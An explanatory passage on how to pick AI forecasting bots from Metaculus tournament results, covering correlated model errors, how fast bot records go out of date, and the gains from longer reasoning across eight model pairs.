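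Selecting forecasters by individual record may also produce a group that thinks alike. Metaculus suggests looking for strong bots that complement each other, because a bot that is excellent in one field may do too poorly in others to make the top ten. The maker of nostreambot, which came 11th in the spring, added the model Grok to the bot's ensemble because Grok's errors had a low correlation with those of the other models. If most of the top bots rely on one company's models, a team made up of those bots may share the models' mistakes.

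Records also go out of date faster for AI systems than for people. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that used OpenAI's o3 model finished 2nd of 96 bots. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's simple bots, which used a newer model, came 18th of 173, and o3 was the fourth-best of the models that Metaculus ran with the same prompt. People's records from one season have a correlation of about 0.7 with their records from the next, but a bot's record may come from a system that its maker has since replaced.

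A new model has no record, so it has to be judged on other evidence in its first season. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, one set to reason for longer before answering, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 without. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this result would have a probability of 0.4%, but the pairs are not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.
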